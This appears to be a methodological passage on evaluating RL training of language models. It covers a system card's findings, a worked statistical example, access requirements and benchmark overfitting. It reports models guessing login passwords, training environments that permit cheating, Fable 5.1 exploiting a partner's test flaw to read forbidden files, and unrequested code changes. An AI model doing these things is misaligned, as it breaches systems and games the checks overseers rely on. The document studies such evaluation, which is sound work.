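### How one developer arranges its tests

Anthropic's September 2026 system card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 covers seven areas in this order: catastrophic risks, cybersecurity, handling of harmful requests, safety of agents, alignment, model welfare (how the model appears to regard its own circumstances) and capabilities. The section numbers in Mowshowitz's (2026) review, *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, show that the next card kept the same order for at least the first four areas.

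The alignment chapter first covers records of the model's use inside Anthropic, then its reinforcement-learning episodes, an automated audit of its behaviour and tests of honesty. A separate part uses the model's internal activity to examine whether the assessment is reliable.

The review of training found a problem that capability scores would not have revealed. Some computer-use tasks showed the model a login screen without giving it a password, and so rewarded guessing one. Anthropic then built new tasks that did not reward guessing. Mythos 5.1 and all the other Claude models tested still tried to guess the login details in every run. A wider audit found that about half of the computer-use environments either encouraged cheating or left it possible. Anthropic had tested new environments for such flaws before training, but with older models that were too weak to find some of the cheats.

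Outside testers found that, in one of thousands of trials, Fable 5.1 exploited a flaw in a partner's test system to read files it should not have been able to reach. Anthropic had not found this in its own evaluations. It rates the incident as low in severity.

The capability chapter reports the number of trials and the standard error for some tests, but these errors may not be comparable. The standard error is 1.6 to 2 points on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which has 66 tasks, and 3.5 to 4.5 points on Terminal-Bench-Science, which has 70. Anthropic attributes the larger error to the fact that a given model solves two thirds of the science tasks either at least 80% or at most 20% of the time. However, the formula also gives 1.6 to 2 points for 660 to 990 independent trials on equally difficult tasks, so the smaller error probably leaves out the uncertainty from the choice of tasks.

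The card compares the model's coding, mathematics and research results with those of other released models, not with those of the same model before reinforcement learning. This comparison helps customers choose between products, but it doesn't measure the effect of the training.

### An invented comparison

The numbers in this example are invented. A developer trains a model on mathematics with rule-based rewards and reports that its score on a public test rose from 50% to 70%. An evaluator obtains the model's versions from before and after training and changes the protocol one step at a time. Each row of the table keeps the changes from the rows above it.

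| Protocol | Starting model | Trained model | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| As reported | 50% | 70% | 20 |
| Proper prompt for the starting model | 56% | 70% | 14 |
| One extractor for both models | 62% | 71% | 9 |
| 400 fresh problems | 48% | 53% | 5 |

Each model answers each fresh problem once. The trained model solves 60 problems that the starting model gets wrong, and the starting model solves 40 that the trained model gets wrong. With $b$ problems gained and $c$ lost out of $N$, the gain is $(b-c)/N$, or 5 points, and its standard error is

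$$\text{SE} = \frac{\sqrt{b + c - (b-c)^2/N}}{N} = \frac{\sqrt{100-1}}{400} \approx 0.025$$

The 95% interval runs from about 0.1 to 9.9 points, so the improvement is only just statistically significant. Halving its width would take about 1,600 problems.

The interval doesn't cover variation between training runs. Suppose the developer trains two more models in the same way, and they gain 2 and 8 points on the same problems. The average gain over the three runs is still 5 points, with a standard deviation of 3. With only three runs, the 95% interval for the method's average gain on these problems is −2.5 to 12.5 points. The developer has some evidence that the first model improved, but can't yet claim that the method reliably works.

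The evaluator also counts wrong and missing answers. On the fresh problems, the starting model gives 192 right answers and 148 wrong ones, and declines to answer 60 times. The trained model gives 212 right answers and 178 wrong ones, and declines 10 times. Training adds 20 right answers and 30 wrong ones, so the trained model is more useful only to someone for whom the harm of a wrong answer is less than two thirds of the benefit of a right one.

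### Why the corrections are not shares of the gain

In the example, 6 of the 20 points are attributed to the prompt and 5 to the extractor, but these two figures depend on the order of the corrections. Another 4 points are attributed to contamination, which leaves 5 points of real improvement.

Suppose the starting model scores 60% with the original prompt and the new extractor. If the evaluator changes the extractor first, the gain falls from 20 points to 11, and the better prompt then lowers it to 9. The prompt now seems to account for 2 points instead of 6, and the extractor for 9 instead of 5. The two corrections overlap because a good prompt also gets the starting model to put its answer where the original extractor can read it.

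Averaging over the two orders would give 4 points to the prompt and 7 to the extractor. Those numbers add up to the total, but averaging divides the overlap by convention, so they don't measure two separate causes.

The fresh problems remove memorised answers, but they may also be harder or cover other topics, so the evaluator can't assume that contamination caused the whole fall from 9 points to 5. The fall may also be due to chance, since the interval for the fresh problems includes 9. The evaluator should therefore publish the scores in every row and use the gain on fresh problems as the main result, without estimating how much of the other 4 points each cause explains.

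### What each check requires

Some checks need only a public chat service, while others need records that only the developer has.

| Access | Checks it makes possible |
|---|---|
| Closed model, through its public service | Accuracy on new problems; right, wrong and missing answers; stated confidence; flattery; both refusal rates; variety; instruction-following |
| Starting model as well | The gain; effects of prompts and extractors; problems gained and lost at large $k$; changes in conduct |
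| Both models' parameters | Token probabilities; contamination detectors; internal signs that a model recognises a test |
| Training code, data and enough compute | Repeated training; random- and format-reward controls; controls trained on repaired tasks |
| Developer's training records | Checker errors at each stage; cheating during training; side effects that appear between stages |

An outsider can measure how well a closed model performs, but not how reinforcement learning changed it. Comparing it with the developer's previous release doesn't isolate that change, because the pretraining data, model size and surrounding software may also differ. An outsider may also be unable to run the partial-question test for contamination, which works best when the model continues raw text rather than replying in a chat.

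Having both models is still not enough to attribute the difference between them to a particular reward. Pan, Liang and Lin (2026), in *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*, point out that a reward's effect is confounded with the choice of algorithm, data and sampling procedure. A developer who claims that a new reward works better should train another model with the old reward and keep everything else the same. Outsiders can do this too if the starting model and training recipe are public and they can pay for the compute.

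### Cost and the order of tests

The easiest check is to re-score stored responses with a second extractor and count how many were cut off or gave no answer. Reading a few dozen responses from each model takes an afternoon. The next steps are to test the models on fresh problems, with a suitable prompt for each, and then to run automated tests of confidence and conduct. Expert review takes longer because people have to check the answers.

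Sampling at large $k$ takes a lot of compute. Sampling two models once on each of 400 problems produces 800 responses, or 6.4 million tokens at 8,000 tokens per response. With 256 samples per problem, the total rises to 204,800 responses and about 1.6 billion tokens. Retraining the model, whether with new seeds or a control reward, usually takes the most compute.

This order lets an evaluator stop early. If the gain disappears on fresh problems, there is little reason to run a large-$k$ study of where it came from. The evaluator should still run the tests of conduct, because a model whose accuracy hasn't changed may still have learned to flatter or cheat. Evaluators should set the stopping rule in advance, or they will be tempted to stop as soon as the results look good.

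Small research groups can reasonably object that they don't have the computing power for all this. Tu and colleagues used about 3,500 GPU-hours, or roughly 27 hours on their cluster of 128 processors. Repeated training is also rare in practice. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026) checked 42 papers on reinforcement learning for language models and found evidence of repeated training in only 1 of the 15 on reasoning and 9 of the 27 on agents and related settings.

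A group with a small budget can use one training run and a few hundred fresh problems to support a claim about one model, as long as the paper doesn't present it as a result about the method. Some useful checks are also cheap. Gupta and Joshi describe an automated procedure that repaired 9 of 11 programming tasks with exploitable tests for a total of $3.60.

### When the suite becomes a target

Once a suite is public, developers can train for it. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking RL Evaluation*, found that training on a benchmark's own training questions gave nearly the same score as training directly on its test questions. This means that the test questions were very similar to the training questions, although in most of machine learning such a small gap would be a good sign that the model handles unseen questions as well as familiar ones. The same kinds of model struggled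 when the researchers changed the type of question, the difficulty or the assumptions in a problem.

The remedy is to publish the method and keep replacing the questions. Anthropic writes that, except where marked, its alignment tests don't share tools, prompts or detailed scenarios with its training. Outsiders can't verify this. An evaluator can offer somewhat better assurance by publishing a cryptographic hash of the questions and the analysis plan before testing. A hash is a short code computed from a file, and any change to the file changes the code. When the evaluator later releases the files, anyone can check that they haven't changed. *Evaluation Cards* includes hashed plans among its transparency measures. Outsiders still can't tell from a hash whether the evaluator ran other tests and didn't report them.

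Training a model to score well on an evaluation suite does less harm when the score is hard to raise without really improving the model. For example, if a developer trains a model to refuse fewer harmless requests, and it does so on new requests without answering more harmful ones, the model has improved. The risk is greatest when the questions are fixed or the judges reward a recognisable style.

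### One score or a profile

A profile reports each property separately, which makes it harder to act on than a single score. If two models are each better on different properties, a manager choosing which one to release still has to judge which is better overall.

In a single score, a gain in one property can offset a loss in another. Suppose a suite gives 70% of the weight to accuracy and 30% to resisting a user's mistaken opinion. A model that scores 50% on accuracy and 95% on resistance gets 63.5 overall. After training, it scores 65% on both, and its overall score rises to 65.0 even though it now gives in to the user seven times as often.

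Anthropic's system card reports results on FrontierCode, a programming benchmark that grades both whether a change to a project works and whether it stays within the task. As Fable 5.1 puts more effort into each task, it meets more of the criteria for correct code, but its overall score peaks at medium effort because it also makes more changes that nobody requested. A user who sees only the overall score might conclude that the model gets worse at programming when it thinks for longer. If the two parts were reported separately, the user could try telling the model to leave other files alone.

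A manager can still reach a decision from a profile by setting limits before the tests. The manager holds back any model that exceeds a limit, such as one on sycophancy or needless refusals, however accurate the model is, and ranks the rest by a score weighted to suit the product. Tu and colleagues suggest a similar rule for training, which stops or slows a run if calibration error rises too far above its starting level, even if the reward is still improving.

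Too many limits create false alarms. If a suite has 20 independent limits, and an acceptable model fails each one 5% of the time by chance, the model has a 64% chance of failing at least one. The developer should keep the list short and repeat a failed test on fresh samples, fixing the number of repeats in advance so that nobody can keep testing until the model passes.
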